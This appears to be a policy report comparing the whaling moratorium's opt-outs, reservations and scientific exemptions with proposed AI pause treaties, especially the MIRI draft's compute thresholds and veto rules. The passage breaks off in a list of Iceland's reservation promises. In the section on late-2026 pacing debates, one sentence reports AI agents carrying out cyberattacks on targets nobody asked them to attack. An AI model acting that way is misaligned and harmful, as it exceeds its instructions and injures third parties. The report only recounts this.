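# How a binding pause on frontier AI could leak through opt-outs and research exemptions: lessons from the whaling moratorium

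## The whaling moratorium and the proposals for an AI pause

The whaling moratorium is a worldwide ban on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, in which the member states of a 1946 treaty meet and vote, adopted it in July 1982. It took effect with the 1985/86 season and is still in force. Some states have continued hunting whales by objecting to the ban, rejoining the treaty with a reservation against it, issuing permits for scientific research, or leaving the treaty. Most of this hunting was lawful or at least arguably so.

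An AI pause would be an international agreement that forbids AI training or research beyond a set limit, either for a fixed period or until its members have met certain conditions. No binding agreement of this kind exists, but there are proposals, including one full draft treaty. Anyone drafting such an agreement has to settle questions that the whaling states settled in 1946: who may change the limits, whether a state may opt out of a change, which uses remain allowed, and how a member leaves. The whaling record shows how governments acted under one set of answers over about forty years.

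### The Whaling Convention and the vote of 1982

Fifteen states signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (the Whaling Convention) in Washington in December 1946. They wanted rules because they had seen fleets exhaust one whaling ground after another. The preamble says in a single sentence that they aimed to conserve whale stocks and so make possible "the orderly development of the whaling industry". Much of the later dispute over the ban goes back to that sentence, because governments that oppose whaling can cite the conservation aim, while those that want to hunt can cite the development of the industry.

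The treaty has a short main text, which is hard to change, and a binding annex called the Schedule, which is meant to change often. The Schedule sets which species are protected, when and where whaling is allowed, and how many whales fleets may take. The Commission amends it by a three-quarters majority of the members voting for or against. Each member has one vote, even if it has no whaling fleet or coastline. An amendment binds every member except those that object in time.

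The early limits show how much the choice of unit can matter. The first Schedule capped the Antarctic catch at 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit equaled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The Whaling Convention barred the Commission from dividing the total among ships, so the fleets raced each other for it. Because the unit combined the species, whalers could deplete blue whales, then fin whales, then sei whales, without exceeding the limit. The Commission didn't abandon the unit until 1972.

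That same year the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment, in Stockholm, called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, but the Commission voted the idea down. The main change over the next decade was in the Commission's membership. It had roughly fifteen members in the mid-1970s, but 37 took part in the decision in Brighton in July 1982 on a ban proposed by Seychelles. Twenty-five voted for it, seven voted against and five abstained. The seven, all of which still had whaling industries, were Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union.

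The ban passed with only one vote to spare. Abstentions do not count towards the three-quarters majority, so it needed 24 of the 32 votes cast and got 25, or 78%. If two of the five abstainers had voted no, it would have had 25 of 34, or just under 74%, and would have failed.

The result was paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, the Moratorium, which sets the commercial catch limit for every whale stock at zero. Subsistence hunts by indigenous peoples have separate limits. Legally, the Moratorium is a quota like any earlier one, so it could pass as a Schedule amendment with three-quarters of the votes, whereas a new treaty would have needed the signature of each whaling state. Using a quota also left the main text as the whaling states had written it in 1946, including the article that lets a government license its nationals to kill whales for science.

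### What an AI pause would limit

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Developers produce one through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast amount of writing. In the later stages, called post-training, developers refine the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and carry out tasks.

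The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), it takes. A compute threshold is a legal limit on that number. It is attractive for a treaty because anyone who knows how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they will run can estimate the number before training begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained. Its weakness is that algorithms and data keep improving, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year.

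The proposal written out as a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Its model agreement, the MIRI draft, appeared in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues want its development to wait until it can proceed safely, which they think could take decades, but they would let people keep using existing models in the meantime. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

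Scher and colleagues give two limits in their main description. They would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a third limit, which forbids post-training (further work on existing models) above 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (16 "H100-equivalents") would also have to move into a monitored facility. MIRI estimates that a cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025 and compares it to what a well-funded university lab owns.

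Rough arithmetic shows how the two kinds of limit work together. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. A cluster of 16, the largest that may stay outside the monitored facilities, would therefore perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second at half its top speed.

| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | About two weeks |
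| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training | Forbidden | From about five months |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, any training | Forbidden | From about four years |

So an unregistered cluster could pass the Monitored Threshold within two weeks, and the run would be discovered only if the owner disclosed it or someone else reported it. The cluster could not pass the Strict Threshold in any useful time. That limit holds only as long as people cannot link many small clusters into one large one, and the draft's research restrictions include work on training across separate sites.

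These limits are low by industry standards. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the Strict Threshold, by 2025. GPT-4 was the first. Even DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues call near-frontier, used about four and five times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and that a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. They also expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement comes into force. A fixed limit would therefore become less strict over time, so somebody must have the power to lower it.

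The MIRI draft gives that power to two bodies. The Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it decides by unanimous consensus, so each member has a veto. The Coalition Technical Body (the Technical Body) works under the Executive Council. It tracks chips, monitors training runs, oversees the restrictions on research and updates the thresholds. In an emergency, its Director-General can change a key threshold alone for up to thirty days, after which the change needs the Executive Council's approval. For a run above the Monitored Threshold, the developer reports its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP to the Technical Body. MIRI adds that the run then needs the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and that the Technical Body can pause the run if it finds something alarming. The Technical Body may also authorise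 certain specialised runs, for instance for narrow safety or medical purposes.

This is nearly the opposite of how decisions are made under the Whaling Convention. In the Commission, a large majority could impose a zero catch limit on seven unwilling states, and states had the right to object in return. In the Executive Council, neither member can outvote the other, so neither founder should end up with a grievance over a lost vote and a reason to want an opt-out. But either member can block a lower threshold it finds inconvenient, and the limit then loosens in effect each year as training methods improve. States that join later would take on rules that Washington and Beijing control, with no vote on the Executive Council unless it admits them. Demands for something like the whaling opt-outs, if they arise at all, would probably come from those states.

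The MIRI draft also differs from the 1946 whaling convention in its aims. Its preamble has one primary purpose, to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, and unlike the convention's, it does not seek the orderly development of an industry. That statement of purpose seems unlikely to survive negotiation unchanged, because governments value AI for medicine, growth and defence. A preamble that weighted those benefits equally with safety would give a reluctant member a basis for resisting restrictions, as the whaling states have had since 1946.

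### Pausing and pacing: the position in December 2026

Most of the political argument in late 2026 is about slowing AI development, a milder measure than a pause. In June, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued a statement on a global slowdown. A petition titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, and Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

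He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with the same access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Last, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

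Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the stronger measure of stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great. He also believes safe development is possible, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The same essay outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without restraint), and pacing itself. He may have softened a little since. In early December, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted that such an agreement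 would last.

Leaks are easier to identify under a pause than under pacing. A pause prohibits certain training runs, so an inspector who finds one has found a breach. Pacing depends on judging, model by model, whether a company has taken enough care, which leaves room for dispute. A pause is closer to the Moratorium, while pacing is more like the catch limits before 1982, when the Commission and its scientists argued each year over how much hunting the stocks could stand. The comparison is loose, since even the MIRI draft permits a good deal of training below its limits.

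On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His main measure is perplexity, which scores how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of text, with lower scores being better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to resolve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki says he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

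Critics objected to using perplexity as the measure. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models cut text into smaller fragments than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per fragment and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Pachocki did write of perplexity "and other measurements", so the objection may not be fatal. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, raised a harder problem on 4 December. He argued that if the limit covers only pretraining, companies will put their effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well, and that this may be more dangerous. His evidence, as reported by The Rupture Brief, is that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same pretraining loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

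The blue whale unit had the same flaw. It set a single limit on a mixed catch, so fleets shifted from one species to the next. A limit on one stage of training would similarly encourage developers to shift to another. The MIRI draft's separate limit on post-training closes at least part of that gap. But the limit is on the number of operations and doesn't account for discoveries that get more capability from each operation, so the draft also has to restrict research into training methods.

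Developers have also halted work without any agreement. The same outlet reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in an essay on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost". The essay names no outside verifier. A company can end this sort of halt whenever it wishes, and its rivals must rely on its word that the halt is happening.

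Governments have not gone as far as the companies' proposals. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two points from the Chinese side. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it remained unclear what kind of incident would call for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. In November, ahead of a further summit in Shenzhen, the American side added that the dialogue would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, the two presidents agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military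 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this in the same week that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and he insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

In the United States, the main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It sets out four layers of checks on the companies, among them evaluation by outsiders and independent oversight at board level. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety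 Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary.

MIRI does not expect states to adopt its treaty immediately, and its *Summary* outlines steps toward it. The United States and China would first make a joint promise about uses of AI that both reject, and begin to track chips at home. Next they would open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs. Verifiable limits on training would follow. By December 2026 the two governments had taken a few early steps along these lines. The understanding on military decisions resembles the first promise, and the incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but neither limits training runs.

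### Where a ban can leak

Any lesson from whaling for an AI pause is therefore inferred by comparing the text of a treaty that has a long record with the text of proposals that have none. The precedents MIRI lists for its draft come mostly from arms control, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the START agreements, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The Whaling Convention is not on the list. There is a case for considering it too, because missiles belong to governments, whereas private firms have done much of the world's whaling and most of its frontier AI development, for profit and overseen by governments that wanted the industry to do well. In both fields, the forbidden activity and legitimate research can also look much the same from outside. An important difference is that a trained model can help build its successor, whereas a dead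 whale does not help anyone catch the next one.

In this report, a leak is any restricted activity that continues despite a ban, lawfully or not. A state can avoid being bound by a new limit if it objects before the deadline. It can leave the treaty and rejoin with a reservation, a statement that excludes the rule it dislikes. It can also license the forbidden activity as research, withdraw, or never join. If no clause permits the activity, the state can rely on weak inspection and even weaker penalties, or wait for the ban to come up for review.

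## How a state opts out of a majority decision by objecting

The right to object to a Schedule amendment comes from the third paragraph of Article V of the Whaling Convention. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The Commission notifies every member government of the amendment, which takes effect 90 days later if nobody objects.
2. If a government objects within the 90 days, the amendment takes effect for nobody for another 90 days.
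3. During this second period any other government may object as well. The window closes at the end of the 90 days, or 30 days after the Commission receives the last objection of that period, whichever is later.
4. The amendment then binds every government that has not objected. It does not bind an objector until that government withdraws its objection.

A state that objects does not have to give reasons, offer a substitute or face any review, and its objection never expires. It can also object to only part of an amendment. When the Commission closed the Southern Ocean to commercial whaling in 1994, Japan objected only to the closure's application to Antarctic minke whales, the species its fleet hunted there.

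The second window protects governments that are willing to accept a lower quota only if their rivals accept it too. Without the extra time, a rival could object on the last day and keep whaling above the quota while the others were bound by it. But the extra time also makes it easier for a government to copy an objection it might never have made alone.

Japan and the Soviet Union, which then had the large Antarctic fleets, were objecting together well before the moratorium. A circular in *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Whaling Convention Of 1946* shows that neither accepted the 1971 sperm whale quotas for part of the southern Indian Ocean. In 1973 Japan objected to three amendments and the Soviet Union to two of them, including the minke whale limit for the coming season, according to a notice reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission, a US government agency. *The International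 Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995) notes that both countries then exceeded that limit.

### The four objections to the Moratorium

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the Moratorium within the deadline. It came into force for all other members on 3 February 1983, a little over six months after the vote. Brazil and South Korea had voted against the Moratorium but did not object to it. Iceland did not object either.

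Footnotes in the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) show that two of the four objecting states, Peru and Japan, later withdrew their objections. Peru did so in July 1983. Japan, under pressure from the United States, withdrew in stages: for whaling on the high seas from May 1987, for coastal minke and Bryde's whales from October 1987, and for coastal sperm whales from April 1988. Norway has never withdrawn its objection, and neither has Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's membership, so the Moratorium doesn't bind either country.

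The Commission's own list, *Total catches since 1986*, groups catches by the legal route each government used. Its yearly entries up to 2018 add up to 5,519 whales killed under objection by Japan, 6,056 by the Soviet Union and 14,037 by Norway. The Soviet Union's large fleet killed its total in two Antarctic seasons, 1985/86 and 1986/87, while Norway's smaller one took thirteen seasons, from 1993 to 2005, to kill about as many. The number of whales killed under an objection therefore depends heavily on the size of the objector's industry.

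Russia has taken no whales under the objection since then. Its only recorded hunts are subsistence hunts off Chukotka in the far east. But it has good reason to keep the objection, because keeping it has no downside and a government that withdraws cannot object again, since the deadline passed in 1983. A state with no frontier AI developers might object to a training limit for the same reason, to keep the option of having some later. The number of objectors would then overstate the immediate leak and be a poor guide to the eventual one.

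### Norway's whaling since 1993

Norway killed 379 minke whales in 1986 and 373 in 1987 under its objection to the moratorium. In July 1986, under threat of American sanctions, it announced that it would suspend commercial whaling, and from 1988 to 1992 it authorised only small hunts under scientific permits. But it never withdrew its objection, so it could resume commercial whaling without anyone else's consent.

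Norway resumed commercial whaling under its objection in 1993. The Commission's Scientific Committee had by then developed a method for setting safe catch limits, but at the annual meeting in May the members again declined to use it. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned. Within days Norway announced a quota of 296 minke whales, and its whalers took the first on 17 June. Some governments that had supported the ban were relaxed about this. Sweden had voted for it in 1982, but its foreign minister, Margaretha af Ugglas, said Sweden could accept limited whaling that did not wipe out the whales being hunted.

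Norway's 1982 objection to the moratorium would not have been enough by itself to keep its hunt open. In a separate amendment, which came into force in January 1986, the Commission had classified the minke whales of the north-east Atlantic as a Protection Stock, and the Schedule forbids commercial whaling on any such stock. Norway had objected to that amendment too, and if it had missed the deadline, the hunt would have closed. If an AI pause had several overlapping limits, on training, post-training and research, an objector would likewise have to opt out of each one in time.

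Norway's government sets its own quotas on advice from the Institute of Marine Research (Havforskningsinstituttet). The Institute bases its figures on the Revised Management Procedure, which the Commission's Scientific Committee devised in case commercial whaling resumed. The procedure uses a formula to calculate a catch limit from past catches and an estimate of the number of whales. Its strictness depends on a "tuning level", the fraction of the original population that would be left after a hundred years of hunting under the procedure. A higher level means a smaller quota. In 1991 the Commission chose 0.72 and rejected 0.66, which Norway and other whaling states had proposed.

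*Frozen in Time* (Altherr, O'Connell and colleagues, 2016), a report for three animal protection groups, traces what Norway did with this number. Norway used 0.72 until 2000. In 2001 that level would have produced a lower quota, because whalers had killed a high proportion of females, so officials switched to 0.66. They later went down to 0.62 and, by 2006, to 0.60, which was looser than the level the Commission had refused. The quota rose from 655 whales in 2000 to 1,052 in 2006. Norway loosened the rule these three times on its own, but it needed the Scientific Committee's agreement to change the formula itself and failed to get it. The committee began its review in 2004 and in 2015 called the proposal's conservation performance "unacceptable".

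The looser rule made little difference to the number of whales killed. The table's figures up to 2014 come from Altherr and colleagues. Those for 2025 follow from *Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota*, an article by the conservation charity ORCA, and those for 2026 from Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026).

| Season | Norway's quota | Whales killed | Share of quota |
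|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 296 | 157 | 53% |
| 1998 | 671 | 625 | 93% |
| 2001 | 549 | 552 | 101% |
| 2006 | 1,052 | 545 | 52% |
| 2014 | 1,286 | 736 | 57% |
| 2025 | 1,406 | 429 | 31% |
| 2026 | 1,641 | 418 | 25% |

Norway's catch peaked at 736 whales in 2014, and since 2006 its whalers have not come near the quota. The number of boats has fallen from 34 in the late 1990s to 10 in 2025. Altherr and colleagues blame weak demand, which had left the home market saturated. Norway has tried to sell abroad, which required a second opt-out, a reservation against the international ban on trade in whale products. Its whalers exported more than 230 tonnes under that reservation in about fifteen years.

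Norway's quota for 2026 shows how little outside restraint remains, since no other member of the Commission had a say in it. *Råd for Nordatlantisk vågehval 2026*, from Havforskningsinstituttet, advised a limit of 1,641 whales, with 1,388 in the north-east Atlantic and 253 around Jan Mayen. That total included unused quota from the four previous years. According to a report from Havforskningsinstituttet, a Norwegian advisory committee on seals and whales declined to support it and wanted to carry over only what remained from 2025, which would have given a limit of 1,152. The government chose the higher figure. Either limit would have covered the 418 whales killed.

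Norway killed about 2,000 minke whales a year in the decade before the ban, and its present catch is roughly a fifth of that. The hunt has stayed small since 2006 because few people want to buy whale meat. A country that objected to an AI pause would have plenty of customers, so its opt-out could weaken the pause much more than Norway's has weakened the whaling ban.

### Why have such a clause at all?

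The states that signed the Whaling Convention were whaling states, and they were giving a future majority power over their industry. They could accept majority voting because the right to object let a government that lost a vote refuse to be bound by the result. They could instead have required unanimity for each change, as many treaties do, but then a single vote against would have defeated the Moratorium.

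The objection clause may also have helped the ban to pass. Spain voted for the ban even though it still hunted fin whales and had objected to a quota on them only a few years earlier. A government in that position can more easily vote for a popular measure if it knows it has another 90 days to object. If Spain and one other supporter had voted no, the ban would have fallen short of the three-quarters majority it needed, though nobody can know whether they would have done so without the right to object.

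Another advantage of the clause is that an objector stays in the treaty. Norway still attends the Commission, remains bound by the parts of the Schedule it did not object to, and calculates its quotas with a version of the committee's method. Peru and Japan kept their seats and later came under the ban. Norway has become less cooperative, however. According to Altherr and colleagues, it stopped sending the Commission data on how quickly the whales it hunts die, and instead gave the data to a smaller North Atlantic body it had helped to found.

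The main argument against the objection clause is that the governments most likely to use it are the ones the rule is meant to restrain. If they opt out, the rule binds mainly states that had nothing to give up. Kenya, Oman and Costa Rica voted for the Moratorium but had no whaling fleets. Four of the seven governments that voted against it objected, including the two with Antarctic fleets.

The objection clause has weakened the Moratorium a little less than this suggests. By April 1988 the Moratorium bound five of its seven original opponents, and a sixth, the Soviet Union, had stopped commercial whaling anyway. Only Norway has killed whales under an objection since then. But the Whaling Convention itself gave states no reason to withdraw their objections. American threats were much of the reason Japan withdrew its objection, and two of the five, Japan and Iceland, found other ways to continue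 whaling.

An AI pause with an objection procedure like Article V would probably work less well than the whaling moratorium. Norway's minke hunt does not undo the protection of blue whales in the Antarctic, but a single objection to an AI pause might be enough to defeat its purpose. The most likely objectors would be governments with frontier developers to protect. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, it might have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China opted out of a pause by objecting, the United States would be in much the same position.

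The delay that an objection causes would also weaken an AI pause. Under Article V, a single objection holds up an amendment for all members, for a total of about 180 days. Suppose the members of an AI pause voted to cut the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. In 180 days, a cluster of 1,000 H100s running at half speed performs almost 8 × 10^24 operations, enough for seven complete runs at the old limit. Developers would know from the day of the vote that they had to finish such runs before the lower limit took effect.

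### Repairs in two other treaties

Later treaties have kept majority voting but restricted the right to object. The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, which regulates fishing on the high seas from Australia to South America, allows a member to object to a decision within 60 days. The member must explain its objection, and the only grounds the treaty accepts are that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against the member or conflicts with the treaty or other relevant international law. The member must also adopt alternative measures "equivalent in effect" to the decision. A review panel then examines both the objection and the alternative measures.

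Russia tested this procedure in 2013. The organisation had set a total catch for jack mackerel and divided it among its members, leaving Russia without a share. Russia objected and set its own quota. The panel agreed that the decision discriminated unjustifiably against Russia, but found that Russia's quota was not equivalent in effect because it would have added to the total the others had already divided. It recommended that Russia fish only if the other members looked likely to leave part of that total uncaught.

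Under these rules Norway would have had a reasonable complaint in 1982. Article V requires amendments to the Schedule to rest on scientific findings, and Norway could have argued that a zero limit for every stock, however abundant, did not rest on such findings. Norway would have had more trouble proposing an equivalent substitute, because a quota of 300 whales is equivalent to a quota of zero only if the panel looks at the health of the stock and ignores the number killed. The equivalence test suits a dispute over shares much better than a ban.

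This procedure would have the same problem with AI. A government that objected to a compute threshold might offer strict testing of each new model as its equivalent measure. A panel would then have to decide whether testing prevents as much danger as the threshold does, although nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. The panel would at least make the objector argue its case in public, which Article V never required.

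The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, goes further by allowing no opt-out from one class of decisions. Its parties can "adjust" the timetable for any chemical already on its lists. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party after six months, including those that voted against it. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996.

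Adding a new chemical, by contrast, requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Governments therefore knew when they joined which substances a majority could restrict further. An AI pause could divide its rules in the same way. A majority could adjust numerical thresholds for everyone, but a new category of forbidden research would bind only the states that ratified it. A faster timetable cost the chemical industry less than it seemed to, because companies were developing substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons and could expect to sell them. Nobody has a substitute for frontier training to sell, so AI negotiators would lack this advantage. A government that could neither object to an adjustment nor block it might leave the treaty, as the Protocol also permits.

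### The veto in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has no objection procedure. Under Articles III and XIV, changes depend on the Executive Council and its vetoes. Scher and colleagues reason that an agreement adapts fastest when few parties have to approve a change. The table compares what happens under each set of rules when one state rejects a stricter limit.

| Agreement | Votes needed for a stricter limit | Effect if one state refuses it |
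|---|---|---|
| Whaling Convention | Three-quarters | The limit binds everyone except the objector |
| South Pacific fisheries | Consensus, or failing that three-quarters | The objector must apply an equivalent limit and face a panel |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustments | Consensus, or failing that two-thirds | The limit binds the refusing state too |
| MIRI draft | All members of the Executive Council | A Council member's refusal stops the limit for everyone; another state's refusal changes nothing |

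Suppose researchers discover a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual operations. A run of 10^23 FLOP can now produce a model that used to take 10^24 FLOP, and a run at the Strict Threshold produces a model well beyond what the drafters meant to allow. The Director-General of the Technical Body uses the emergency power to cut the Strict Threshold to 10^23 FLOP. The cut applies immediately to every member, which already improves on Article V of the whaling convention, where an amendment takes at least 90 days to take effect.

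The cut expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. If one of the two members approves but the other says the evidence is weak, says the cut would hurt its medical research, or doesn't answer, the threshold returns to 10^24 on the thirty-first day for every state in the agreement. The cut would have delayed runs at that limit by a month, after which a developer with 1,000 H100s could finish one in about 23 days, and a developer with 10,000 in a little over two.

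Under Article V, the reluctant government would have stayed at 10^24 alone while the rest moved to 10^23. Under the MIRI draft, its refusal keeps everybody at 10^24. The difference may be small between two close rivals, although the second outcome looks worse. A government that saw its competitor opt out of the lower limit would be tempted to do the same, and Article V provides a second objection window for that purpose. If the limit stayed at 10^24 for everyone, the willing member could still hold its own developers to 10^23 by domestic law, but it would face the same fear of falling behind.

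Under the draft, the member that wanted the emergency cut would have another way to preserve it after it lapsed, because inspectors from both countries must approve each monitored run. That member could tell its inspectors to refuse every run above 10^23. If the agreement let inspectors refuse on such grounds, most of the cut would remain in practice, and each side would have a veto over the other's training as well as over the rules. However, the two sides would then argue over individual runs, and the other side could retaliate by refusing runs that nobody thinks dangerous.

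The veto also preserves whatever rule is already in place, which protects a strict limit when a government wants to relax it. Neither Washington nor Beijing could raise the Strict Threshold by itself. The whaling rules lack this protection, so Norway was able to lower its tuning level by itself three times.

Each new member of the Executive Council would make tightening harder. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with significant power, or with leverage over AI development, may join it. If each member had a 90% chance of approving a given emergency cut, and they decided independently, two members would both approve it 81% of the time, and five would all approve it only 59% of the time. Real governments watch each other and bargain, so these figures only illustrate the trend. Adding states would win their support for the agreement but slow the Council's decisions.

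The draft removes the opt-out for states outside the Council, which can only accept a new threshold, leave the agreement, or not join. A Council member that objects blocks the threshold for everyone instead of only exempting itself. Drafters could soften this veto by letting an emergency cut stand until the Council agrees to lift it. A milder change would be to write a schedule of falling thresholds into the original agreement, which one Council member could stop only with the other's consent. Under either change, a member could use its veto to keep the stricter limit. The United States and China would also have to accept future cuts that neither could stop alone, a kind of commitment the whaling states of 1946 declined to make without a right to object.

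## How Iceland rejoined with a reservation against the ban

Iceland did not object to the moratorium in time, so the moratorium bound it. Iceland later left the Whaling Convention and, twenty years after the 1982 vote, rejoined with a reservation against the moratorium, which gave it roughly what an objection would have.

Iceland had a reason to wait because the Moratorium required the Commission to assess the ban's effects by 1990 at the latest and consider other catch limits. In 1990 and again in 1991, Iceland proposed quotas it considered sustainable, and the Commission rejected them (Davies, 2011, *Iceland and European Union Accession*). In December 1991 Iceland announced that it would leave the Commission on 30 June 1992. Its fisheries minister called the Commission "no longer a viable forum" for managing the region's whales. Iceland then helped found the North Atlantic body to which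 Norway later gave its data.

Iceland killed no whales during its ten years outside the treaty. It also had no vote in the Commission, and Davies thinks its absence weakened the whaling states' case internationally. It wanted to rejoin without accepting the ban.

### Three meetings and a one-vote majority

In June 2001 Iceland sent a document to the United States government, which keeps the treaty's records, to join the Whaling Convention with a reservation to paragraph 10(e). The members disagreed about whether to accept the reservation and whether the Commission could decide the matter. The table combines counts from the International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001) and its press releases from the two meetings of 2002.

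| Meeting | Question | For | Against | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, July 2001 | May the Commission rule on the reservation? | 19 | 18 | 1 absent |
| London, July 2001 | Should it refuse the reservation? | 19 | 0 | 3 abstained, 16 refused to vote |
| London, July 2001 | Should Iceland attend only as an observer? | 18 | 16 | 3 abstained, 1 absent |
| Shimonoseki, May 2002 | Does the 2001 decision stand? | 25 | 20 | None recorded |
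| Cambridge, October 2002 | Is Iceland a member? | 19 | 18 | None recorded |

The sixteen members that refused to vote in London thought the vote was illegal. If they had voted, they would still have lost 19 to 16. The vote on the Commission's power to rule was closer, and would have gone the other way if one member had switched.

Iceland applied again in May 2002 with the same reservation and lost by five votes. It then walked out, as the International Whaling Commission's *Press Release from 54th Annual Meeting* (2002) records. Its opponents still wanted it to rejoin. Britain's fisheries minister, Elliot Morley, told Just Food that Iceland's application was welcome, "but not with a reservation".

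Iceland submitted its third application on 10 October 2002. Four days later the Commission held a special meeting in Cambridge, called mainly to settle quotas for indigenous hunters of bowhead whales. The International Whaling Commission (2002) reported that after "a series of procedural votes" it agreed by 19 to 18 that Iceland was a member. Davies describes the deciding motion more narrowly, as a ruling that the chairman was not bound by the 2001 refusal. He adds that Iceland was allowed to vote on the motion and voted in favour.

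Iceland's own vote therefore decided the matter, as the Irish conservation group IWDG noted at the time. Without it, the count would have been 18 to 18, short of a majority. With a margin of one, each of the other eighteen supporting votes was equally decisive, but Iceland was the only supporter whose right to vote depended on the result.

Within days, the Environment Ministry of Sweden, one of the eighteen, called its delegation's vote a mistake and said the country would try to take back the decision, according to Reuters' *Swedes say supporting Iceland whaling was a mistake*. The Foreign Ministry replied that the delegates had followed instructions from Stockholm. Sweden failed to undo the result. Because Iceland needed to win only once, its opponents had needed a majority at every meeting to keep it out.

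### The promises in the reservation

Iceland's reservation came with three promises. Their text is in Verdragenbank's *International Convention for the regulation of whaling*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database:

- Iceland would not authorise commercial whaling before 2006.
- After that it would not authorise any while the Commission's talks on a management scheme for whaling were making progress. This promise would lapse if the members completed the scheme but did not lift the Moratorium within a "reasonable time".
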